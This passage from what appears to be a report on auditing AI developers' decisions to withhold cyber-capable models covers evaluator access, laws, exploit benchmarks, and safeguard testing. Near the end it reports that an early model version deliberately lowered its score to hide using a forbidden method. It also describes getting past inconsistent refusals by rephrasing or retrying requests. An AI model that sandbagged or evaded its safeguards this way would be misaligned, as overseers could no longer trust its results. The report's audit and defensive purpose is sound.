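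AAL-4, very high assurance, assumes that the company will exploit every opportunity to cheat. It borrows methods from arms control verification. Separate teams inspect facilities without warning, check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers, while the computers keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Governments would probably have to take part. The paper describes this level as infeasible at the time of writing but says it might become feasible in late 2027. It estimates that audits at either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

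### The level that a withholding decision needs

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They do not say which level would suit a decision to withhold a model, but AAL-2 seems appropriate given the claims behind such a decision.

Most safety auditors look for dangers that a developer has played down. With a withheld model, sceptics suspect the developer of exaggerating the dangers, which is partly easier to check. If the model solves new problems supplied by the auditor, the developer did not make up the ability. An auditor could establish that within weeks at AAL-1, but could not address Schneier and Lie's objection that the public has seen only selected successes, because the auditor would have no full record of the attempts behind them. At AAL-2, the auditor gets samples of the testing logs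 and can repeat internal tests, and Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picking among the things an audit at this level can detect.

The safeguards claim also needs the deeper access. A developer that wanted to keep its model scarce could give the auditor weak safeguards that would fail testing. To rule that out, the auditor has to see which safeguards the company built, which it rejected, and how each performed in the company's own tests. For the containment claim, AAL-2 can reveal sloppy access control in the records the auditor samples, but it cannot rule out a theft that the company missed or hid. A government relying on containment against a foreign intelligence service would want more assurance than AAL-2 can provide, but the higher levels are not yet available.

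Access to the developer, at any of the four levels, cannot show whether the benefit claim is true, because most of the evidence on benefit is held by partners, maintainers and the organisations left out of the release. An audit of a withholding decision therefore also needs interviews with these groups.

AAL-2 also has a timing problem. Only about two months separated the announcement of Mythos Preview from the general release of Fable 5. If a three-month audit had begun with the announcement, the question it addressed would have changed before it finished. The auditor could start before the announcement, while the company is still deciding, or publish a quick finding on capability and add the rest later. Cost is a weaker objection, since a $1 million audit would equal 1% of the value of the free usage that Anthropic promised its partners.

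### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the leading companies promised something close to this depth of access. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and much of the risk lies in the company's own procedures, which tests of the finished model don't reveal. Both points matter more for a restricted release, because the model may never be released publicly.

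Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It focuses on models that covertly work against their developers, but the same design suits the five claims behind a withheld model. Apollo warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

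Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of model architecture. It adds that Anthropic cannot forbid publication and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. These are good terms, although an auditor who cannot see user data may have trouble checking who has been using a restricted model and for what.

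OpenAI took longer and gave less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would hinder an auditor who depends on interviews.

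On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements explain what they will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the scale as six people for four months.
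- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and will separately assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

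The Transluce agreement is the most useful one to study before negotiating, because *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states its conditions plainly. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members, decides on each request for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will receive them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

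Others drew the same conclusion about the programme as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

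By December, outsiders were working inside both companies, but under different conditions. OpenAI's four assignments cover the behaviour of its models, its tests and its safeguards during training and internal use. None of them covers whether the company was right to limit access to a model such as GPT-6 Cyber. METR has more room to address such a question at Anthropic, where its public analysis can cover risk levels, incidents and company practices.

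### The access to negotiate

An auditor checking a withholding decision should ask for the following in writing before work begins.

- **The model with its safeguards off.** Otherwise a refusal could hide the very ability under test. The auditor also needs the same model with the best safeguards the company has, because the safeguards claim concerns what those can stop.
- **The exact version the company is withholding.** Developers keep many variants of a model. The agreement should identify the one behind the public claims, and the auditor should compare the statistical pattern of its answers with that of the version partners use.
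- **Logs.** These should include access records from the cloud companies as well as the developer, and records of the original tests. If privacy rules out reading users' conversations, the auditor can still ask for account names, dates and volumes of use.
- **Internal evaluations.** The auditor needs the failures and abandoned attempts as well as the successes, with the budget and human help that went into each.
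- **Unpatched findings.** The auditor should see the complete list and choose which ones to examine. Reading them on the company's premises, on a device that stays there, reduces the danger of a leak.
- **Staff interviews.** The auditor should choose whom to speak to, and the company should promise not to punish anyone for answering. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.
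- **The right to publish.** The agreement should set a date and guarantee that the conclusion will appear, whatever details the company removes.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is tolerable in a six-week review of testing methods, since the assessor can illustrate its points with released models. In an audit of a model that nobody outside the company may use, the same ban would block the entire report. Even if selected partners have the model, the auditor and the company could later disagree about whether it counts as released. The auditor should insist on an exception that lets it publish its overall conclusion.

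If auditors find a way past the model's safeguards, the company should have time to fix the flaw before anyone describes it publicly. That delay should cover only details of the flaw, because the repair doesn't require the company to withhold other findings, such as evidence that public models are just as capable.

Companies have legitimate secrets, and there are established ways to protect them. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where a small "clean team" examines a rival's confidential data and takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. They also want test environments that prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests, since a developer that knows the tests can prepare the model for them.

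The developer may still refuse to provide some items. In financial auditing, a refusal without good reason counts against the company, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt the same rule. The audit report should list each refusal beside the claim it affects. For example, if a developer withholds its failed tests, the auditor can report that the model succeeded but not how often, and should not assume a rate that favours the developer.

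### Who can compel access

Every arrangement described so far depends on the developer's consent, and the US federal measures of 2026 did not change that. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that officials had completed the framework on time. The tests are meant to take place before models are widely released, so they are well suited to withheld models, but developers can decline them.

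The White House accord of 29 September is broader but no more binding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge can cover unreleased models, since a company's safety practices include how it handles them. Each company chooses the auditor and the terms.

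Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or to investigate serious risks at the European level. It can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. However, the act covers only models that a company supplies for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges for them. A release to a few chosen European customers appears to qualify, but research and development before a model reaches the market is generally exempt. The Commission may therefore be unable to act if a developer uses a model only internally or gives it only to American partners.

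American state laws offer auditors less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These duties can apply even when only selected outsiders use a model, but the act does not give independent auditors a right of access. Two California proposals from 2025 deal with the supply of auditors instead. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a channel for complaints about them.

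| Measure | Can it compel access for an audit? | Does it reach a model that is not publicly released? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 and the August testing framework | No, the tests are voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pledge | Yes, as part of a company's safety practices |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, if selected customers in the EU have it; generally not before it reaches the market |
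| New York RAISE Act | No right of entry for independent auditors | Probably, once selected outsiders use it |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No, developers would volunteer for certification | Only if the developer submits it |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | No, it regulates auditors | Only indirectly, through the conduct of whoever audits it |

The same two questions apply to other state measures, such as Illinois SB 315. Readers can usually answer the second from the definitions of "developer" and "deploy", because a duty that begins only when a company offers a model to the public will not cover most restricted releases.

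Courts and regulators can also force a company to hand over documents. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what he said were dozens of similar incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was also conducting an inquiry into the industry. Lawsuits and inquiries may produce evidence that no voluntary audit would get. But they usually begin after something has gone wrong and take a long time, so they are little help to a bank that wants to know this month whether a warning is true.

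### The dispute over British access

Voluntary access can disappear quickly. In a letter published in September, the AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that the company gave the institute no explanation. If so, the European Commission probably had no claim to access either, because nobody in the EU had received the model.

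A second setback followed within weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

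That reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in government systems, it makes sense to repair those systems before more people have the model. But this justifies only a short delay, and only for a model whose abilities are still unknown to potential attackers. The reason is much weaker for a model the public can already use, even if the institute would have received a version with fewer safeguards.

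On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was then withholding from the public. He did not give a full list, so the announcement did not make clear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit described the change as a reversal of the American policy.

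The agreements with developers remained voluntary after the reversal. Narayan said he was confident the institute would be able to test the newest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An auditor planning to use the institute's results should arrange a second source of tests and find out before the work starts whether a government can interrupt it.

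## Testing what the withheld model can do

An auditor with access can use laboratory tests to largely settle claims about what the withheld model can do, how it compares with public models, and how well its safeguards work. The auditor gives the withheld model a set of tasks with its safeguards off, gives the same tasks to the best public models, and then tests the withheld model again with its safeguards on. Much of the argument over Mythos Preview arose because people compared results from different conditions, so most of the auditor's work is keeping the conditions equal.

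### The procedure

1. Record the exact version of the withheld model and test no other.
2. Fix the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, budget and settings that draw out the most a model can do. This includes the harness, the program that passes the model its task, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results.
3. Choose the tasks, define success and set the number of attempts before seeing any results.
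4. Run the withheld model with its safeguards off.
5. Run the best public models on the same tasks, with the same budget and number of attempts.
6. Run the withheld model again with the best safeguards the developer has.
7. Report every attempt, including the failures, with its cost and any human help.

Budgets can be equal in tokens, hours or money, and the choice matters. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile essay by flyingpenguin, points out that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. An attacker with $1,000 can therefore buy five times as many tokens from the older, public model. Money is usually the fairest measure, but the auditor should also report tokens and time.

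The record should also include the test settings. Anthropic ran the cyber tests in its system card at default effort and with the model's extended thinking switched off, although the model could use a separate tool to reason between steps. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the company gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each puzzle and its older models 30. Fewer attempts make an average less precise but don't raise it, so the critic at flyingpenguin is wrong to think this favoured the new model. Readers could check that only because Anthropic had published the number of attempts.

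### Four kinds of task

| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | The model understands the flaw and can trigger it | Whether it would have found the flaw unaided, or remembers a published answer |
| Write an exploit for a flaw the tester supplies | The model can turn a flaw into control of a program | Whether it can find such flaws, and whether the exploit would get past defences missing from the test |
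| Break into a simulated network | The model can link many steps into a complete attack | Whether it would succeed against defenders who notice and respond |
| Search real software for new flaws | The model has an ability that memory cannot explain | How often it succeeds, unless the tester counts all attempts and false alarms |

Tests built on known software flaws become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic tried, in all ten attempts, and the company concluded that the set was no longer very informative about leading models. Models may also draw on solutions they have memorized. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had already published. They turned to zero-days partly because a model cannot have read about a flaw nobody knew.

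Testers can also reduce the problem by using only flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues did this in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), using twelve attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on a blockchain. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. With only twelve contracts, one or two large ones can largely determine the total, and the comparison covers only Anthropic's models.

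### Exploits for known flaws

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which required full control of the browser component. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72%), but the test left out the browser's sandbox. Almost all the successes also used the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. In the critic's reading of the chart, the rate of full control fell to 4.4%. hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, another unofficial reading, gives an overall success rate of 85.2% for the same test. The figures are compatible because the overall rate includes partial control, where the model makes the program crash in a way it can steer.

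The critic concludes that Mythos Preview has almost no advantage over earlier models. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since the company suspects that Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper public model, also recognised the two most promising flaws but could not turn them into exploits. But the ability to turn flaws into exploits is what worried Anthropic. In the repeat test, Mythos Preview could exploit only a few of the flaws it received. Anthropic counts four, against one that Opus 4.6 could exploit only unreliably.

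ExploitBench, one of two academic benchmarks from May, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Software checks for 16 abilities and replays the exploit with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so a model cannot pass by guessing one arrangement. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, counting its successes in both versions of the test. No other model gained full control with the standard harness, though one did so with two flaws when it used a proprietary harness.

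ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each attempt lasts two hours, and the main results come from runs with security defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successes that used a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36. Those extra successes are real break-ins, but they don't show that the model could exploit the intended flaw, so the auditor should decide beforehand whether to count them.

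These results support the claim about exploitation much better than the Firefox figures do, because they cover many more flaws and outsiders designed the tasks. They are not fully independent, because Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. However, it gave the ExploitBench team the transcripts, and the team verified the results. In September Anthropic said that its newer restricted model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both benchmarks and on the Firefox test. By then the Firefox flaws had been public for months, so an auditor would have to check whether the models had learned about them in training.

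### Simulated networks and small samples

In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. In a later round it succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as good.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the observed success rate and *z* = 1.96:

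- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it runs from 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two rounds, which together contain nine successes in 20 attempts. If nothing had changed between the rounds, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (*p* = 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The model may well have improved, but these results aren't strong enough evidence of it. To have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need 40 to 50 attempts in each round.

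The two rounds may also have used different versions of the model. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, says the institute's original results came from an early version that seems notably weaker than the one Anthropic launched. An auditor who skipped the first step of the procedure could mistake a change of model for a change in test conditions, or the reverse.

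The sample is small, but three complete takeovers are enough to show that the model can take over undefended networks. Comparing its success rate with another model's would require far more attempts. The same essay reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public, scored about as well on this network. At least for attacks of this kind, the evidence does not show that Mythos Preview could do substantially more than a public model.

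Auditors need to interpret failures with the same care. If a model fails all ten attempts, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends to 28%, and an attacker can make more than ten attempts.

Large samples can also mislead. A mechanical calculation for the Firefox test gives a narrow interval of 67% to 78% for how reliably the model succeeds when the same two flaws are available. But the 250 attempts mostly converge on those two flaws, so they provide very little information about how many browser flaws the model can exploit.

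### Searches for new flaws

Carlini and colleagues searched for zero-days by giving the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated, and ran the program to check whether possible flaws were real.

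The researchers also ran a larger test on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes important open-source software. The models had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The researchers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next).

- Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first tier in 150 to 175 cases and the second about 100 times. Neither got beyond a single crash at the third.
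- Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a handful in the third and fourth. It reached the fifth on ten separate, fully patched targets.

A difference of ten successes to none is unlikely to be luck (Fisher's *p* is about 0.002), but the successes were rare, at roughly one per 700 attempts. Both facts belong in an audit report, because an attacker who can make 7,000 attempts needs only one success, whereas someone with a single program to attack would probably fail.

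The cost of finding a flaw includes the runs that fail. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. They point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. An auditor who compares a public model's cost with the $50 figure would make the withheld model look much cheaper than it is.

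Critics have also asked how ordinary fuzzers would have performed. The essay at flyingpenguin objects that the cyber section of the system card never mentions them. The objection is fair for the claims about finding flaws, since anyone can already use a fuzzer. The OSS-Fuzz results partly answer it, because fuzzers had run on those projects for years and the model still found something new. But they don't show what extra fuzzing would have found for the same money. The auditor can find out by running a good fuzzer on the same entry points at the same cost. The objection is weaker against the claims about exploitation, because a fuzzer finds crashes but doesn't write exploits.

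Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the strongest outside evidence on the model's ability to find flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's tests with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, whereas Opus 4.6 had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Mozilla had to fix all 271 in its own product, so it had little reason to report false ones. But the comparison was uncontrolled. The two searches may have differed in staff, budget and coverage of the browser, and another public model might have found many of the 271.

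XBOW, a security company, compared models more directly. According to the penetration tester's essay, XBOW found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both had only the source code and could not probe the live site. XBOW also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes. At equal cost, GPT-5.5 might catch up if it could make several attempts for the price of one by Mythos Preview.

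### Could small public models do the same?

The strongest challenge to the comparison claim came from Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and a second came close.

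Fort gave the models the single function (a named block of code) that contained each flaw, so they did not have to search for it. For FreeBSD, he also explained that part of the function's input came from the network. For OpenBSD, he went further and told them which comparison in the code to think about. In the library example, this is like handing someone the page of code that shows a reader's loans and asking whether it checks the card number. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaws on their own. He argued that a good harness can narrow the search and a cheap model can then do much of the analysis.

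A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the maintainers had fixed it. Fort ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and the patched code. The models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code, and only one model was right every time.

A false-alarm rate of two in three would make a large search almost useless. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce ten true alarms and 6,660 false ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a freshly patched function closely resembles a flawed one. Even at 1%, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

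Later tests made the models search for themselves. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five public models the entire file that contained each flaw, with eight attempts per model. None found either flaw reliably. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. When Semgrep showed it only the relevant function, it named at least two of the flaw's three elements every time.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate harness, in which the model first planned how to divide the file into sections and a fresh copy then examined each section. With it, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 found it in none, although both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. If the two companies judged success similarly, Opus 4.6's improvement from none of eight to three of three is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's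 *p* is 0.006). Both tests used the same model, so the difference most likely came from the elicitation.

Vidoc Security still chose the file in advance. In *System Over Model*, Fort removed this help as well and scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Several rounds of automatic checking left hundreds of reports. Aisle reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest scores and found some real flaws, a few of which the maintainers had confirmed. All the work for the article, including other experiments, cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

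Fort also repeated the test on vulnerable and patched code, this time giving the models the whole file. Six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file only once. That is a large improvement, but the count excludes false reports of other flaws. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside researcher's run of the same pipeline on about 50 files with two open models. A model found the real flaw, but the pipeline buried it among false alarms.

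By August there was better evidence that public models could find new flaws. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an open model reproduced Anthropic's findings and discovered new zero-days. The models ran in a harness where one copy of the model kept a journal and decided which specialised copy to run next.

The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the same conclusion. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability, of low severity. Aisle then scanned the corrected code and found six more, according to Fort's comments under the penetration tester's essay. Aisle later claimed that it had also beaten systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI on curl, six to zero. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and neither comparison shows that the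 competitors had equal budgets.

Aisle, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all sell security tools, so each benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. The penetration tester adds that Schneier, who has cited Aisle's results, apparently advises the company. These interests are a reason for the auditor to repeat the tests, but they don't make the results wrong. Aisle and Vidoc Security also published material that lets others inspect their work.

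A fair test would give every model the same complete codebase, without hints, and the same budget. The test would include code with known flaws, the patched versions of that code, and code with no known flaws. The auditor would count every alarm and the hours people spend checking them, then compare the cost per confirmed flaw. Success on a showcased flaw should count for little, because later models' training data may include descriptions of it.

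On the evidence so far, the comparison claim is fairly weak for finding flaws, at least when a skilled team builds the harness. It is stronger for exploitation. Aisle asked its models to reason about exploits but not to build any, and Vidoc Security did not attempt any. However, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* claims that outsiders had built a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw with Opus 4.6 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If so, the gap may be small for easy targets, but ExploitBench suggests it remains wide for harder ones.

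### Reasons a result may be too low

A model may fail a test because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time, an error called under-elicitation. Under-eliciting the withheld model makes it look safer than it is, while under-eliciting the public models makes the withheld one look more exceptional, which suits a developer that wants to justify a restriction. Opus 4.6's results on the OpenBSD flaw show how large the error can be.

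An auditor should put as much effort into getting good results from the public models as the developer put into its own. The companies behind those models could suggest the best settings, and so could critics such as Aisle. The auditor could also borrow a technique from ExploitBench, where one version of the harness encourages a model to continue if it stops before using its budget, and warns it when the budget is almost gone. Testing at several budgets also helps. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the auditor should report the result as a minimum.

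A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a personal wiki that summarises the system card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Those were not hacking tests, and the rate in hacking tests could be quite different. A model might hide an ability if it expected developers to respond by restricting it, or attack more freely than usual if it believed the target was not real.

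In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an early version of Mythos Preview lowered its own score to conceal that it had used a forbidden method. It had obtained the exact answer to an estimation question this way, and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Anthropic says it found no clear case of such concealment in the final version. The incident shows that a poor score can be deliberate, although the model was not trying to hide a dangerous ability in this case.

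An auditor can check for deliberate underperformance by giving the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, one that looks like a puzzle and one that looks like ordinary work, and comparing the success rates. An auditor with access to the model's written reasoning can also search failed attempts for signs that the model identified the task as a possible test or stopped early on purpose. Neither method can rule out concealment. Success is more reliable evidence than failure, because a working exploit shows that the model can write one, while a failed attempt may be deliberate.

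### Repeating the tests with safeguards on

Suppose a withheld model, tested with its classifiers switched off, completes a simulated attack in 40% of runs, while the best public model does so in 10%. These figures support the capability and comparison claims, but they don't show how much of the attack a customer could complete after a general release. To judge the safeguards claim, the auditor has to repeat the same runs with the classifiers on.

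The auditor should test two safeguards, the model's own refusals and the classifiers that block requests, separately and then together, because a developer can change one without the other. Cloudflare, a partner in Project Glasswing, found that Mythos Preview's refusals were real but inconsistent. In one case the model found and confirmed several serious flaws, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. Cloudflare got a different answer when it rephrased the request. Even an identical request could succeed one time and fail the next.

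A refusal rate measured with one attempt per request overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again. If a block stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The attempts may not be independent, though, and the developer may close an account after repeated refusals. The auditor should test with accounts that the developer can close, and let skilled testers rephrase requests or split a job into harmless-looking parts.

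The auditor should report how many of the original tasks the testers can still complete, and how much extra time or money that takes. A refusal in the middle of a task may come too late, because the model may already have supplied the hard part. The auditor should also test the whole product as customers would receive it. With Fable 5, for example, that includes answers from Opus 4.8, which takes over the cybersecurity questions.

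The auditor should also test the safeguards on legitimate work, such as checking a bug report, writing a patch or reproducing a flaw for a maintainer. Suppose one setting stops 99% of dangerous tasks and 40% of legitimate ones, while another stops 90% and 5%. Neither setting is better on both measures, so the auditor should report both rates for each and compare them with the thresholds the developer wrote down before the tests. If no setting meets both thresholds, the developer's claim that safeguards are inadequate holds for those tested. If one does, the developer needs another reason to withhold the model.

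## Using coordinated disclosure and embargoes as evidence

In a laboratory test, the developer supplies the model and can refuse to continue. When someone reports a flaw in real software, people outside the company hold part of the evidence. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details after a patch or a deadline. The maintainer then has a dated message, usually a reply, and often a patch, and the model's developer cannot alter any of these afterwards.

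### One disclosure from start to finish

wolfSSL is a software library that encrypts internet connections. In March 2026 Anthropic found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could pass as the real one. The dates below come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company's public page on the finding, and from MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), an entry in the CVE catalogue, which gives publicly known flaws a number.

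| Date in 2026 | Step | Record it leaves | Who outside Anthropic can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logs the flaw and reports it; wolfSSL acknowledges the report the same day | Anthropic's log, the report and the reply | wolfSSL for the report and the reply; nobody for the moment of discovery |
| 30 March | wolfSSL reserves a CVE number | The reservation date in the catalogue | wolfSSL and MITRE, then anyone once the entry is public |
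| 8 April | wolfSSL releases the patch | The new version and the changed code | Anyone |
| 9 April | wolfSSL publishes the catalogue entry | A description, a severity score and a credit to the finder | Anyone |
| 21 April | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds an assessment | A dated note in the same entry | CISA |
| 2 June | Anthropic publishes its own account | The page on the finding | Anyone, by comparing it with the patch |

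By 9 April, two days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, anyone could confirm that an Anthropic researcher had found a critical flaw in widely used security software. The patch took 13 days, and Anthropic published its account 55 days later.

Some of these records are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic explains that "acknowledged" on its dashboard means only that the maintainer responded, not that they agreed. wolfSSL scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which matches the model's own rating of critical, but no outside security firm rated it. wolfSSL also issues the CVE numbers for its own products, so the CVE number is not independent confirmation. CISA noted that there were no known attacks and that a successful one would cause a total loss of security. That note helps defenders set priorities, but nothing in it indicates that CISA tested the flaw itself.

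None of the outside records identifies the model. wolfSSL credited Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic itself attributed the discovery to Mythos Preview. wolfSSL can confirm that the flaw was real and serious, but not how many attempts the model made or how much a person helped. The auditor has to get that part of the capability claim from the developer's logs, and can check those logs against the maintainer's dates.

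Many disclosures leave less evidence than this one. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish a security notice, and some release a fix without one. An auditor who searched only the CVE catalogue would miss those flaws and might wrongly conclude that the developer had invented them.

### Deadlines and their reasons

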